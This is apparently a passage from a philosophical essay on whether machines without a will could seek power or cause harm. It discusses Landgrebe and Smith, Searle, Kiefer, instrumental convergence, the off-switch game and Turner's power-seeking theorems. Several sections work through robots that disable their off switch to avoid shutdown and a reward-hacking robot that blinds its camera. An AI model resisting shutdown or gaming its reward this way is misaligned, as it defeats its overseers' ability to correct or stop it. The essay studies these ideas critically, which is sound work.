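Landgrebe and Smith's book relies more on the other premise, about emulating the brain. Simon is not sure that the brain is fully complex, because neuroscientists disagree about how much chaos a healthy brain has. But his main objection is that "emulation" can mean two things.

Forecasters usually cannot say more than a few hours ahead exactly which houses a hurricane will hit, but they can build models that produce storms which behave as hurricanes generally do. Philosophers would call the particular storm a token and hurricanes in general a type. Similarly, it may be impossible to build a digital copy of a particular person that would make all the same choices. This matters to people who hope to survive death by uploading their minds, though Simon doesn't think it settles even that question. But somebody who wants to build AGI needs only a new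 example of a type, a system with human-level intelligence, which need not be as complex as a human.

Landgrebe and Smith do sometimes ask for an account of the token, the individual mind. Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, quotes a passage in which they write that explaining how mind and body are related would require understanding the functions of all the cells that contribute to consciousness, for individual human beings and not just for general types. That may be a reasonable demand on someone explaining a particular person's memories, but it is no reason to think that an engineer has to meet it.

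Simon points out that the same difficulty arises with artificial neural networks. Unless you know a network's exact parameters, you cannot build a copy that will always decide as it does, because a slightly stronger link between two units might change a decision and much of what follows. Nobody concludes from this that it is impossible to build another network that is equally good.

He also compares the problem to popular music in the 1980s, when drum machines placed beats on a grid and missed the small irregularities of human drummers. Musicians still made music with them. A sceptic who said the machines could never make music because they could not replicate a drummer would have had to show that the difference in sound made the result something other than music.

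Landgrebe and Smith do not address the distinction between token and type in their reply. They say instead that a system can produce output like that of a complex system without being one. ChatGPT's output resembles that of a human intelligence to some extent, but ChatGPT is not complex in their sense. They add that nobody can engineer a machine that answers a heckler with a witty riposte.

They are right that resemblance is not identity, and sometimes this is all that matters, since a simulated hurricane doesn't make anybody wet. But as Rapaport says, an emulation can be the real thing when what it emulates is handling information. A program that simulates a chess player really does play chess. Looking after children in a playground, another of their examples, is mostly not a task of this kind. Much of what people fear from AI is, such as writing a persuasive letter or finding a flaw in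 a bank's software, and the harm from such tasks depends little on whether the program is a complex system.

Simon also considers a possible reply from Landgrebe and Smith, that human complexity must have something to do with human success, so a machine would need the seven properties to match it. He answers that computer systems can have some of these properties too. In Conway's Game of Life, cells on a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive, and this simple rule produces patterns that one often has to run the program to discover. A neural network's parameters keep changing during training. Training can also be chaotic or nearly so, and it can be non-ergodic because it gets stuck in one region of the possible settings and never explores the others.

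Landgrebe and Smith deny that programs like the Game of Life model complex systems. They also say that a machine always works within a fixed space of possible states, while evolving things do not. This is a fair point about the Game of Life, whose rule never changes and which takes in nothing from outside. Some of Simon's other examples fit the properties only loosely. He counts a language model's handling of context as context dependence, although Landgrebe and Smith mean a shifting border between a system and its surroundings. So he has shown that computer systems can have several of the seven properties, but not that they can have all of them.

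Landgrebe and Smith say that having one of the seven properties is enough to make a system complex. By that definition a chaotic program is a complex system, so they can no longer claim that computers only run logic systems. They could require all seven properties instead, but then they would have to explain why intelligence needs each one, and it is not obvious what gravity, for instance, contributes to reasoning.

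### An imperfect copy

Rapaport's main objection is that an imperfect emulation may be good enough. In his terms, one system simulates another if it produces the same outputs from the same inputs, by whatever method, and emulates it if it also goes through the same steps. He says most AI researchers aim for simulation, and only of cognition, not of everything else a brain does. Human abilities also vary a great deal, so a machine would only have to fall somewhere within the human range.

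Rapaport gives the example of self-driving cars. Landgrebe and Smith want the reliability of a mathematical proof, which they say nobody can attain where complex systems are involved. But human drivers are not that reliable either. He thinks the important question is whether self-driving cars would have fewer serious accidents in total, even if they had some accidents of a kind that humans don't.

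He also suggests that a thinker may need incomplete models. An animal that noticed everything around it would be too overwhelmed to act, and a hot-air balloonist who tracked every molecule of gas would fly worse. If this is right, the gap between a model and the world is not a disadvantage unique to machines.

Landgrebe and Smith replied that Rapaport had invented the demand for perfection, and counted 33 uses of the word in his essay. They claim instead that nobody can model any complex system, including the one that lets a foraging parrot master a new situation without trial and error. They write that people do not understand how the parrot does this and so have no idea how to emulate it "at any level of exactness".

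I think both sides overstate their case here. Rapaport is wrong to say that Landgrebe and Smith use "adequate" to mean perfect, because their definition allows for harmless errors. But he had some reason to read them this way, since they also write in their book that inexact predictions are not enough for an AGI that is to replace humans in complex tasks. The phrase about any level of exactness also conflicts with what they say elsewhere. In *Why machines do not understand*, Landgrebe and Smith (2023) accept that machines can partially emulate the human mind and body, as a weather forecast partially emulates the weather.

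Comparing the mind to the weather does not help the impossibility argument. Pilots and farmers rely on weather forecasts, which have improved for decades without a revolution in mathematics. If machines can partially emulate the mind, how good the emulation must be will depend on the task.

Rapaport also asked what turbulence, one of Landgrebe and Smith's favourite examples of a complex process, has to do with thinking. They answered that the blood vessels supplying the brain's neurons are full of turbulence, and that electric currents spread through the brain in a pattern with turbulent features. This shows that turbulence occurs in the brain, but not that a machine would have to reproduce it to think. Blood flow is not specific to thinking, since organs such as the kidneys need it too. The reviewer for Astral Codex Ten similarly argued that the brain does more than produce intelligence,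 and that it is unclear how many of its processes one would have to emulate.

Rapaport also objects to Landgrebe and Smith's use of the word "impossible". Mathematicians have proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop, and Landgrebe and Smith mean "impossible" in that same sense. Rapaport finds no such proof in their book, only a survey of known methods that fail and the opinions of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg that no better ones will come. He compares this to arguing that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough.

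Landgrebe and Smith responded that mathematics can capture only regularities, and that this restriction almost certainly comes from human biology. But a biological limit applies to what human mathematicians can write down, and it leaves open whether a training process could find something they cannot.

### Building without a model of the target

Several of these replies rest on Landgrebe and Smith's view that engineers can build a device to given requirements only if they have a mathematical model that predicts how it will behave. They argue that nobody has such a model of human or even parrot intelligence, so nobody can engineer it.

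Landgrebe and Smith's argument confuses a model of the device with a model of whatever inspired it. Aeroplane designers need to know how their wings will behave, but they don't need a theory of birds. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who said that we still don't understand feathers but we can fly. Landgrebe and Smith draw a conclusion about the brain from a principle about the device, which requires them to assume that the device is a copy of the brain. The critics dispute that assumption.

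The principle seems too strict even for devices. Two other critics in the symposium took Landgrebe and Smith to be saying that every machine needs a mathematical model to verify its behaviour. They disagreed, arguing that machines need a testing scheme, which doesn't have to be mathematical. They said that no mathematical model exists of how car or aeroplane tyres slow a vehicle by friction, but companies still make and test tyres.

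The same is true, to a much greater degree, of AI systems that learn. Their designers choose an architecture, a body of data and a way of scoring the output, and training then adjusts millions or billions of parameters until the scores are good. The designers do not start with a theory of the skill. Even if the trained network counts as a mathematical model of the skill, people can obtain that model without having understood the skill.

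Landgrebe and Smith come close to admitting this. They quote a paper in which Landgrebe (2022) compared the design of deep neural networks to alchemy, because designers try out data and architectures until something works. But a field can resemble alchemy and still produce working machines, in which case its practitioners have succeeded without the kind of model that Landgrebe and Smith say engineers must have.

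Landgrebe's example was AlphaFold, which supports both sides to some extent. Its designers built simple geometrical relations between the parts of a protein into the system, and they relied on decades of laboratory work that had determined the structures of many proteins. But they did not have to write down how a chain of molecules folds. Landgrebe and Smith attribute AlphaFold's success to its detecting patterns that evolution has conserved, which would account for its weakness on unfamiliar families of proteins. If they are right, a learning system can work without a theory, but it still needs regularities in its data.

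Landgrebe and Smith's argument should therefore be that the human world has too few regularities to learn from. They argue that after a few exchanges, there are more ways a conversation could have gone than there are stars in the universe, so nobody could collect the training material. The same reasoning would also rule out learning Go, which has more legal positions than the observable universe has atoms. Yet they report that AlphaGo came up with strategies that were not in the examples its engineers supplied, by having two algorithms play against each other.

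A better reason is that the rules of Go stay the same while the human world keeps changing, so old data can mislead. This is a real weakness of systems that learn from a fixed body of data. But it doesn't show that a machine cannot have these abilities, only that they will go out of date, as human expertise does, unless somebody retrains the machine or it can look things up.

The opponents of Landgrebe and Smith sometimes claim too much as well. According to the universal approximation theorem, a neural network can approximate any continuous function. Simon thinks this is a remarkable achievement and complains that Landgrebe and Smith sometimes treat it as a limitation, as if it showed that networks can only fit curves. Other opponents appeal to the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, which holds roughly that a quantum computer could emulate any physical process. Landgrebe and Smith reject the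 case that AI's defenders build on the theorem and the principle, and they can do so without refuting either. The theorem implies that a suitable network exists, but not that anyone will find it with the data and computing power available. Likewise, the principle implies that an emulation is possible, but not that anyone will manage to build it with those resources.

### What evolution did without a model

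In 2010, David Chalmers gave an argument for human-level AI that does not depend on copying the brain. Evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight or an understanding of what it was producing. People have foresight, so they should be able to produce such intelligence too, and probably much faster. If the argument works, evolution is a direct counterexample to the idea that only someone with a model of intelligence can produce it.

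Landgrebe and Smith answer that nobody can engineer a process like evolution, because nobody has a mathematical account of how evolution works. They also argue that a machine cannot change in the open-ended way that living things do, because its designers based it on a model with a fixed space of possible states, and the machine is limited to a fixed space too.

People can breed for a result without a model of what produces it. Farmers bred wheat and dogs for thousands of years before anybody knew about genes, by choosing the results they liked. Landgrebe and Smith even grant, in their reply to the symposium, that people can create intelligence without mathematics, by having children. Parents and breeders do start with living material, which supplies most of what is needed. But that makes the material the obstacle for engineers rather than the lack of a model, so Landgrebe and Smith have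 to argue that computers are the wrong material. Their argument relies on the claim that computers can only run logic systems, which is doubtful if having one of the seven properties of complex systems is enough to make a program complex.

Chalmers's argument has its own weaknesses. Evolution had billions of years and a whole planet, and it may have needed a lot of luck. Animals were also tested in the real world, where those that misjudged an unfamiliar situation often died. Machines are trained against a score, usually on recorded data or in a simulation, and they can learn to score highly without learning to cope with anything the score leaves out. So evolution shows that nobody needs to understand intelligence to produce it, but it does not show that engineers will succeed.

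### What a rival has to be good at

Landgrebe and Smith ask whether a machine could model the world well enough to cope with it, but to win a struggle with people, a machine would only have to do better than they do. Similarly, an investor can get rich without a model that predicts the stock market by being wrong a little less often than the people on the other side of the trade.

Landgrebe and Smith say that machines are bound to fail because they must use inadequate models of language. Their examples include a machine that answers an urgent cry for help with a routine question and one that does not understand a pun. Rapaport replied that people under pressure fail in these ways too, and that an AGI with these failings "might still 'rule the world'". His remark applies to most of the limits that Landgrebe and Smith describe. A limit on how well anything can predict the world, for example,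 also affects humans.

Machines may turn out to be worse than people at the tasks that matter most, but a proof that neither can model the world completely is no reason to expect this. Humans gained control over the future of chimpanzees without having a complete model of a chimpanzee.

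## Whether a machine without a will can seek power

Simon made a similar point in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* He suggested that some computers might beat people at the tasks that bring power, and added in brackets, "just ask the chimpanzees". He presumably meant that humans are limited too, and that their limits did not protect the chimpanzees.

In their reply, Landgrebe and Smith misquoted the joke as "just as the chimpanzees", which turns the animals into an example of creatures that outdo humans. Their real answer was that nothing can seek power without a will.

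If they are right, even a machine that beat people at everything would have no use for power. Simon (2023) praised the book's arguments in his review but was not persuaded by the book as a whole, and he ended with "I am still afraid".

### Two reasons for denying machines a will

By a will, Smith means the capacity to have intentions and goals. *Where this is no will there is no way* (Thomson, 2023), an interview about the book, makes the broadest form of the claim, that algorithms are not the sort of thing that can want, desire or intend anything. Human will is behind ChatGPT's apparent miracles, because people at companies such as OpenAI wanted to build it and its users supply it with resources and power.

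In support of this view, Smith told Dormehl that nobody can model the will mathematically. This argument has the weakness that Simon and Rapaport found in the case against AGI, because it assumes that a machine could have goals only by copying whatever gives humans theirs.

Landgrebe and Smith's other reason, which does not depend on complex systems, comes from the American philosopher John Searle, who held that computation is "observer dependent". A dollar bill is a piece of paper whatever anyone thinks, but it is money only because people treat it as money. On this view, the electrical processes in a computer are real, but they count as thinking or wanting only because people interpret them that way. If this is right, even a machine that behaved exactly like a person would have no will.

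But the argument from observers doesn't show that such a machine would be harmless. Without observers, a dollar bill could no longer buy anything, but a heat-seeking missile would still turn towards an aeroplane's engine, even if "seeking" is only a way of speaking. Nobody thinks the missile needs a will to seek heat, so Landgrebe and Smith need to explain why a machine would need one to seek power.

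They might answer, as Smith does about guns, that a person aimed the missile. *The Hat Cupboard*, a newsletter that summarizes the book, gives the reasoning that without a will AI has no autonomy, and without autonomy it remains an extension of human will and intentions. The University at Buffalo announcement goes further and traces every AI application to human intentions, including intentions to produce random outputs.

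The example of random outputs works against the conclusion. Someone who writes a program to produce random numbers intends it to produce a number, but does not intend the particular number that comes up. Similarly, a company can intend its software to find ways of raising profits without intending the particular way it finds. Landgrebe and Smith accept in their reply to the symposium that machines do not always behave as their makers intend. So the human intentions behind a machine do not guarantee that its behaviour will fit them.

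*Machine Intentions*, a philosophical paper that defends AI researchers on this point, describes a more careful version of the view, in which a machine's agency is at most derived from its designer's, even if the machine sometimes surprises the designer. Such surprises may still be dangerous if this view is true.

### Searle's answer to Bostrom

Searle applied his argument to AI risk in *What Your Computer Can't Know* (2014), a review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for the *New York Review of Books*. He concluded that there is no real danger of superintelligent computers rising up and killing people on their own initiative. He argued that computers have no beliefs, desires or motivations, and that their designers only make them behave as if they did.

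Searle considered the objection that appropriate behaviour might be enough. He agreed that it is for many purposes, such as flying a plane or winning at chess, where it doesn't matter that the computer is unconscious. But he thought Bostrom's worry was different, because the fear that a maliciously motivated superintelligence will destroy humanity depends on the malicious motivation being real, which he thought was impossible without consciousness.

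This is a good reply to somebody who fears malice, but the scenarios that worry Bostrom do not involve any. His best-known example is a machine that uses up everything people need to live because its only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on AI risk, had made the same point six years before Searle's review, when he wrote that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but you are made of atoms that it can use for something else.

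Searle conceded that an unconscious computer can fly a plane. Such a computer can also fly one into a mountain, which he would not have denied. He also found it easy to imagine robots that kill everyone they see because a conscious person programmed them to. He denied that computers could intentionally set out to destroy people. But a disaster can happen without anyone intending it, and Searle gives no reason why an unintended one must be small.

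### Whether only living things can care

In *On the possibility of deep alignment*, Alex Kiefer (2025) of Monash University uses the physics of living things to reach a conclusion close to Searle's. His subject is alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act on human values, and he asks whether today's systems could have values at all.

Kiefer's argument starts from the difference between a fire and a digital computer. Once somebody has lit a fire, it spreads by its own activity. He thinks living things are more elaborate versions of this process. In an animal, small random fluctuations in cells and nerves help produce its behavior and give it the capacity to start something new. Engineers treat such fluctuations in a computer's circuits as noise and design against them, so that the same program always does the same thing on any suitable machine. Kiefer compares a computer to a sign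 made of burning letters. The message depends on the shape that somebody gave the fire, and anything else that glowed could replace the flames.

On this view, desire requires activity that comes from within, in a system whose mental processes cannot be separated from its physical ones. A program fails this condition because it can be copied onto another computer. Kiefer concludes that current mainstream AI systems cannot truly care about anything, because they are not alive.

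He regards this as partly good news, because it makes him doubt that such systems will become successful Machiavellian agents on their own. He also sees a conflict between great power and real agency, which people fear in combination. He argues that digital systems can become very powerful because they copy knowledge to one another easily and without loss, but that real agency needs hardware whose "software" dies with it, which rules out such copying.

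A system without values cannot share human ones. Training may make an AI system look as if it cares about people, but Kiefer thinks nobody can trust that appearance to hold up in new situations. In his view, the most serious immediate existential risk would come from trusting such systems. Landgrebe and Smith also hold that machines cannot want anything, but they promise readers a life without fear.

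Kiefer also accepts that systems without desires might gather resources. He imagines a powerful program that predicts the next piece of text and takes its own earlier outputs into account. In theory, it could learn to take control of resources so that it only received inputs that were easy to predict, or to alter the part of its memory that records its errors. He takes a simpler example from earlier work on AI safety, in which a cleaning robot is rewarded when its sensors register no mess and can earn the reward by switching off its camera.

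Researchers call this reward hacking. Kiefer expects it to get worse as systems that learn from rewards become more sophisticated, and he compares it to drug addiction. Human addicts can see reasons to stop because they care about other things besides the drug. A system that only maximizes a reward can have no reason to do anything else. So on his account, the lack of real motivation makes this kind of behaviour more likely, which is the opposite of what the will argument requires.

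Kiefer's theory of life is speculative, and he notes its odd consequence that plankton count as deeply aligned with human beings. He also leaves open whether engineers might build machines with real desires on a different kind of hardware. Even if he is right about desire, his examples show why this does not settle whether machines are dangerous.

### Steering without wanting

The will argument relies on an ambiguity in the word "goal", like the one Simon found in "cope". A chess program has the goal of winning in the sense that its moves reliably lead to wins, even against opponents who try to stop it. A human player has this goal in the further sense that she wants to win and would be disappointed to lose.

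If having a will means having goals in the way the player does, machines may well lack one, but Landgrebe and Smith have not shown that seeking power requires a will in this sense. If it means only having goals in the way the program does, then seeking power plausibly requires a will, but some machines already have one. Their argument works only if "will" has the first meaning when they deny it to machines and the second when they connect it with power.

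The psychologist Steven Pinker, one of the sceptics Landgrebe and Smith cite with approval, separates intelligence from motivation and says that no law turns intelligent agents into ruthless megalomaniacs. Bostrom also separates the two, and would agree that a machine need not have any particular motive. But he thinks it may pursue power anyway, because power is useful for so many other goals.

Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, gave an early version of this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He imagined a robot built to play chess. If somebody destroys the robot, it will never play chess again, so a robot that chooses its actions by how much good chess they lead to will tend to prevent its own destruction, even if nobody built in a fear of death. By the same reasoning, it will tend to acquire more computing power. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", by which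 he meant tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them.

Bostrom generalized the argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His instrumental convergence thesis is that certain things would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Despite the title, the thesis depends on means-ends reasoning rather than on a will. Bostrom points out that an agent that placed no value on its own survival could still have reason to survive until it had finished its work.

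Stuart Russell's version of the argument is the most familiar. A robot that has to fetch the coffee can't do it if it's switched off, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off. He defended the example in a public exchange in 2019 with Yann LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Facebook, who thought that machines would not try to preserve themselves unless people built in that drive. Russell answered with a toy problem in which the robot's only reward is for fetching the coffee and somebody might switch it off. The best solution is for the robot to disable that person, even though it has no hatred, survival instinct or desire for power.

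Suppose, for example, that the robot gets 1 point for delivering the coffee, and there is a 5 per cent chance that someone will switch it off first. Its expected score is 0.95 points if it leaves the switch alone and 1 point if it disables the switch. Any procedure that picks the action with the higher expected score will disable the switch, whether or not it feels anything.

LeCun replied that one would have to be very stupid to give a powerful machine such an objective without safeguards, and that a robot has no reason to resist once it has delivered the coffee. The calculation partly supports him. With a penalty of 0.1 for disabling the switch, disabling it is worth only 0.9, so the robot leaves it alone. But if the chance of being interrupted rises to 20 per cent, leaving the switch alone is worth only 0.8, and the robot disables it despite the penalty. The designers would also have to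 think of every other way the robot could avoid interruption, such as locking the door.

Russell proposes making the machine uncertain about what people want. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues analysed this idea in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). Suppose a robot calculates a 70 per cent chance that its plan is worth 1 point to its owner and a 30 per cent chance that the plan is harmful, worth minus 2 points. If the robot blocks its off switch and goes ahead, it can expect 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1 points. If it leaves the switch alone, and the owner uses it only when the plan is harmful, the robot can expect 0.7 points, so it does better by letting the owner decide. This result depends on the owner judging the plan well and on the robot not becoming too confident that it knows what the owner wants.

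In both examples the robot's behaviour depends on its objective and on what it takes to be true. Neither robot has a will in Landgrebe and Smith's sense, but one blocks the switch and the other leaves it alone. Knowing that a machine lacks a will therefore does not help predict whether it will resist being switched off.

### A theorem about power

The chess robot and the coffee robot are only examples, and somebody could easily invent a robot whose goal gives it no reason to resist. Alexander Turner, Logan Smith, Rohin Shah and colleagues (2021) looked at goals more generally. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, they proved that in certain environments most goals make it best to keep options open.

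The paper uses a standard model of decision-making, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, and it is optimal if no other policy collects more reward in the long run. Turner and his colleagues define the power of a state as how well an optimal agent could do from there on average, if one did not know in advance what it would be rewarded for:

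POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here s is the state, R(s) is the reward for being in it, and V*(s) is the total reward that an optimal agent collects starting from it. E is the average over the reward functions (possible sets of goals) under consideration, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count compared with immediate ones. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the present state, which doesn't depend on what the agent can do next. The fraction in front converts the total into an amount per step.

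Suppose an agent can either stop or go on. If it stops, it stays in state A forever. If it goes on, it reaches a junction where it chooses B or C, and then stays in that state forever. The rewards for A, B and C are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The agent cares about the long run, so the reward for passing through the junction hardly matters.

Stopping is best only if A has the highest of the three rewards. Each state is equally likely to have it, so stopping is best one time in three and going on two times in three. The junction also has more power than A. The power of A is the average of one random number, which is 1/2, and the power of the junction is the average of the higher of two, which is 2/3. If going on kept 99 end states open instead of two, it would be best 99 times in 100.

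The theorem holds without random rewards. Any three different rewards, say 1, 2 and 3, can be assigned to A, B and C in six ways. A gets the 3 in two of them, and in the other four it is best to go on. More generally, Turner and his colleagues prove that if the options after one choice include a copy of the options after another, then for at least half the ways of shuffling the rewards, the choice with more options is at least as good. They say that such symmetries exist in many environments where somebody can shut the agent down, because shutdown usually leaves it with only one future.

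An optimal policy can be written as a table that lists an action for each state, and a table has no will. But if a machine follows the table and the theorem's conditions hold, then for most reward functions it will avoid the state in which it is switched off. Landgrebe and Smith could refuse to call this "seeking" power, but people would have the same reason to worry about the behaviour.

### What the theorem leaves out

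The theorem is a good answer to the claim that seeking power requires a will, but it is a much weaker argument that real AI systems will seek power. Its authors warned that they had not proved this about any future superintelligent agent. Real systems seldom follow optimal policies, and they do not see the whole state of the world. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power*, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli (2022) showed that the result also holds for less-than-optimal systems, provided that changing their settings can redirect them equally well towards any of the outcomes.

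The theorem counts possible goals, but developers do not pick goals at random. In the example, a third of the reward functions make it best to stop, and a developer who wants a machine that stops when told to will try to produce one of those. The theorem does not show how hard this is, because the share of possible goals with some feature is not the probability that training will produce a goal with that feature.

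Turner also came to believe that training a system with rewards does not generally produce one that tries to get as much reward as possible, and he argued this in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022). The rewards change the system's habits, and those habits need not form a single goal. If so, a theorem about the best way to collect reward may be a poor guide to what a trained system will do.

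The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024) that the leading theorems do not support the fear that artificial agents will disempower humanity. One difficulty is that an agent can gain "power" in Turner's sense, as it does by moving from A to the junction, without taking anything from anyone. People keep their options open all the time, for instance by saving money or learning a language, and very few try to take over a country. To infer a risk of takeover from the theorem, one also has to argue that machines would want so many options that they would try to deprive people of theirs, and that they would succeed.

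In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to work out which choices a superintelligent agent with randomly chosen desires would tend to make. He finds a bias towards choices that allow more choices later, which agrees with Turner, and a bias towards keeping its present desires, which agrees with Bostrom. He also finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, because a gamble averages over good and bad outcomes and so is less often the best of several options. He finds no bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concludes that his results support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe weakly at best.

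The size of the bias also matters. If stopping leaves a thousand end states open and going on leaves a thousand and one, the same reasoning makes going on best only about 50.02 per cent of the time. The bias is large when one choice closes off nearly everything, as being switched off does, and small when both leave many end states open. An attempt to overthrow humanity would be a gamble, so the bias against leaving things to chance could make a machine less likely to try it, unless the machine was confident that it would win.

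Christian Tarsney (2025) examines this condition in *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* He sees some truth in the claim that power is useful for many goals, but doubts that it predicts much, because we often can't tell which of two options brings more power without knowing what the agent wants. A scientist and a politician would disagree about whether a laboratory or a seat in parliament is worth more. The claim predicts more about an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, since that much power would help with almost any goal. If Tarsney is right, instrumental convergence is a poor guide to how weak systems will behave, but a better one for very strong systems.

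Supporters of the risk argument can also point out that developers don't choose goals at random. Companies want AI agents that complete long tasks, such as running a business or winning a contract. Money, information and access to computers help with most such tasks, and an agent switched off halfway will not finish. So the goals that developers choose may favour gathering resources more than Gallow's randomly chosen desires do. But customers also want agents that stop when told to and don't spend money without asking, so developers have strong reasons to train for this. Theorems cannot settle which pressure is stronger. The behaviour of actual agents, including in 2025 and 2026, is better evidence.

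None of these critics relies on the claim that machines have no will. Thorstad's and Gallow's objections concern what agents with goals would do, so they would be just as strong if machines had desires in the fullest sense. They are better grounds for reassurance than the will argument, although they cannot show that an AI takeover will never happen.

### What a will would add

If Landgrebe and Smith are right about the will, no machine will ever hate people, envy them or take revenge on them. Nor will any machine resent its work or long to be free, as the robots do in Čapek's play. That would rule out the plots of many films and some of the things Smith found that people fear. It would also make no sense to blame a machine for the harm it does, so people would have to look for those who built it, sold it or used it carelessly.

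A machine without a will would lack malice, but it would also lack the pity, shame, boredom and fear of punishment that often hold back people who seek power. Nobody could appeal to its conscience, and threats would work only if the threatened outcome counted as a loss under its objective. The lack of a will does offer some protection, because human ambition tends to outlast any particular task, while a machine with a limited task may have no reason to do anything once it has finished. How much protection this gives depends on whether people give machines limited tasks.

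## Harm from machines that lack judgment

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden summed up the will argument by saying, "The robots won't take over because they couldn't care less." The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith agreed that nothing matters to the computers people build, but he took this as a reason to be careful with them. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell quotes both remarks in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, a tribute she gave after his death. Most patients would worry if their surgeon didn't care what happened to them. If Landgrebe and Smith are right about what machines lack, putting machines in charge of things may be dangerous because they lack it.

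### Calculation in place of judgment

In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Cantwell Smith separated reckoning from judgment. Reckoning is skill in calculation. Judgment is fair and open-minded thinking by someone who cares how things turn out, takes responsibility for acting and fits the action to the situation. He thought that no approach to AI, past or proposed, had begun to address how to build judgment, and Mitchell thinks this is still true. She considers even AI systems' gold medals in mathematics competitions to be reckoning.

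Cantwell Smith wrote that he was terrified people would rely on reckoning where a situation needs judgment. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers had checked a case by asking ChatGPT whether it was real.

He also feared that people who are too impressed by reckoning would come to expect the same of human minds. If a school marks essays with software, for example, pupils will learn to write whatever scores well, and after some years their teachers may think that this is good writing.

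One can turn the first fear into an argument against the comfort that Landgrebe and Smith offer:

1. Machines cannot judge.
2. People will give machines decisions that need judgment.
3. Such decisions often go badly when nobody exercises judgment.
4. So people will come to harm, and the more such decisions they hand over, the more harm there will be.

According to Landgrebe and Smith, engineers can never remove the danger by building a machine that judges well, so the stronger their impossibility claim is, the worse the outlook for anyone who has to live with a machine's decisions.

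They could deny the second premise by arguing that people who understand what machines lack will stop asking them to judge. Landgrebe told Dormehl that engineers who accepted the book's message would build better systems by concentrating on what is feasible. Smith thought that some of the message was already getting through, since people were giving large sums to AI projects that then failed. But this works only when failures come early and are easy to see, because people learn to trust a system that fails once in ten thousand uses.

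The third premise also needs care. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Judgment* (2023), a review of Cantwell Smith's book, argues that his idea of judgment is highly idealized. It may be a good standard for intelligence, but it doesn't make clear when people should use AI. The review also notes that people worried about calculation displacing judgment long before AI. Many human officials fall short of the standard too. For example, a tired clerk who refuses a claim because one box is empty exercises no judgment, and a program might treat the claimant better.

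In *The Singularity—an Urban Legend?* (2015), a short essay for the website Edge, the philosopher Daniel Dennett wrote that if a program proves better than human experts at diagnosis, doctors will have a moral obligation to use it, whether or not it thinks. Each step like this makes sense on its own. Nobody should do long sums by hand, and a doctor who overrules a better machine invites a malpractice suit. But Dennett worried that people who take every such step will end up handing control of their lives to "artificial agents that can't think", giving them authority far beyond their competence.

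Dennett saw nothing wrong with delegating the drudgery of thought to machines, as long as people don't deceive themselves about what the machines understand and they keep their own skills alive. He thought the first condition was very hard to meet, because people always credit helpful machines with too much understanding. Landgrebe and Smith are more confident, insisting that somebody who chats with a program knows it is a machine and at most tricks herself for the moment. But in the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated conversation, and was surprised to find that many users believed it really understood them.

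On the second condition, Dennett warned that people who depend on machines may be helpless when the machines stop. He thought that if the internet crashed, the panic could destroy society within days. He gave no argument for such a short time, and a crash that engineers could repair in a week would presumably do less damage. But his general warning does not depend on that forecast or on whether machines will ever think, though he had no objection in principle to the idea that they might.

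### Ruling without general intelligence

Fjelland also worries that skills tend to degenerate when people stop practising them. One of his examples is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which sailed from Bermuda to Boston in June 1995 on autopilot, using GPS for its position. About an hour out of port, the cable to the GPS antenna came loose. The receiver began estimating the position from speed and heading, without accounting for wind and current, and the ship drifted off course for more than thirty hours. An officer did not see a buoy he was expecting but reported that the ship had passed it anyway. The ship ran aground near Nantucket, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was, but nobody was hurt.

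The US National Transportation Safety Board listed the officers' overreliance on the automated bridge system among the probable causes, along with poor training and flaws in the system's design. This supports Fjelland's account, but the officers trusted the wrong instrument, which is different from having lost a skill. They had a second navigation instrument that showed the right position, and they did not compare the two.

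Fjelland sees the same danger in reading and writing. A student who lets a chatbot write her essays misses the work that turns scattered facts into knowledge, much as somebody who copies formulas without doing the exercises never learns mathematics. He compares this with Plato's *Phaedrus*, where a king tells the inventor of writing that it will weaken people's memory. Fjelland agrees that it did, but thinks that the loss was small. He considers the new loss more serious because constant access to search engines and chatbots can make people feel that they master the world, so they may not notice what they have lost.

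He also mentions propaganda and surveillance. Machines can flood the news with falsehoods, and he says that China uses AI extensively to watch people, as do supposedly democratic societies. He thinks one can take these threats seriously without believing that AI is about to match humans at general tasks.

This amounts to computers ruling the world only in a loose sense. Fjelland's argument comes closest to that when he discusses what people believe. He quotes Kevin Kelly, the first editor of *Wired*, who holds that technological progress is inevitable and that people have a moral obligation to increase technology. Fjelland dismisses this as metaphysics, but he says many leading figures in Silicon Valley share the view, and for that reason he thinks computers may rule without general intelligence. He doesn't explain how the belief would lead to this. Presumably he means that people who think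 nobody can choose won't try to, and the result will be much the same as if the machines had decided.

### Whose wishes the machines serve

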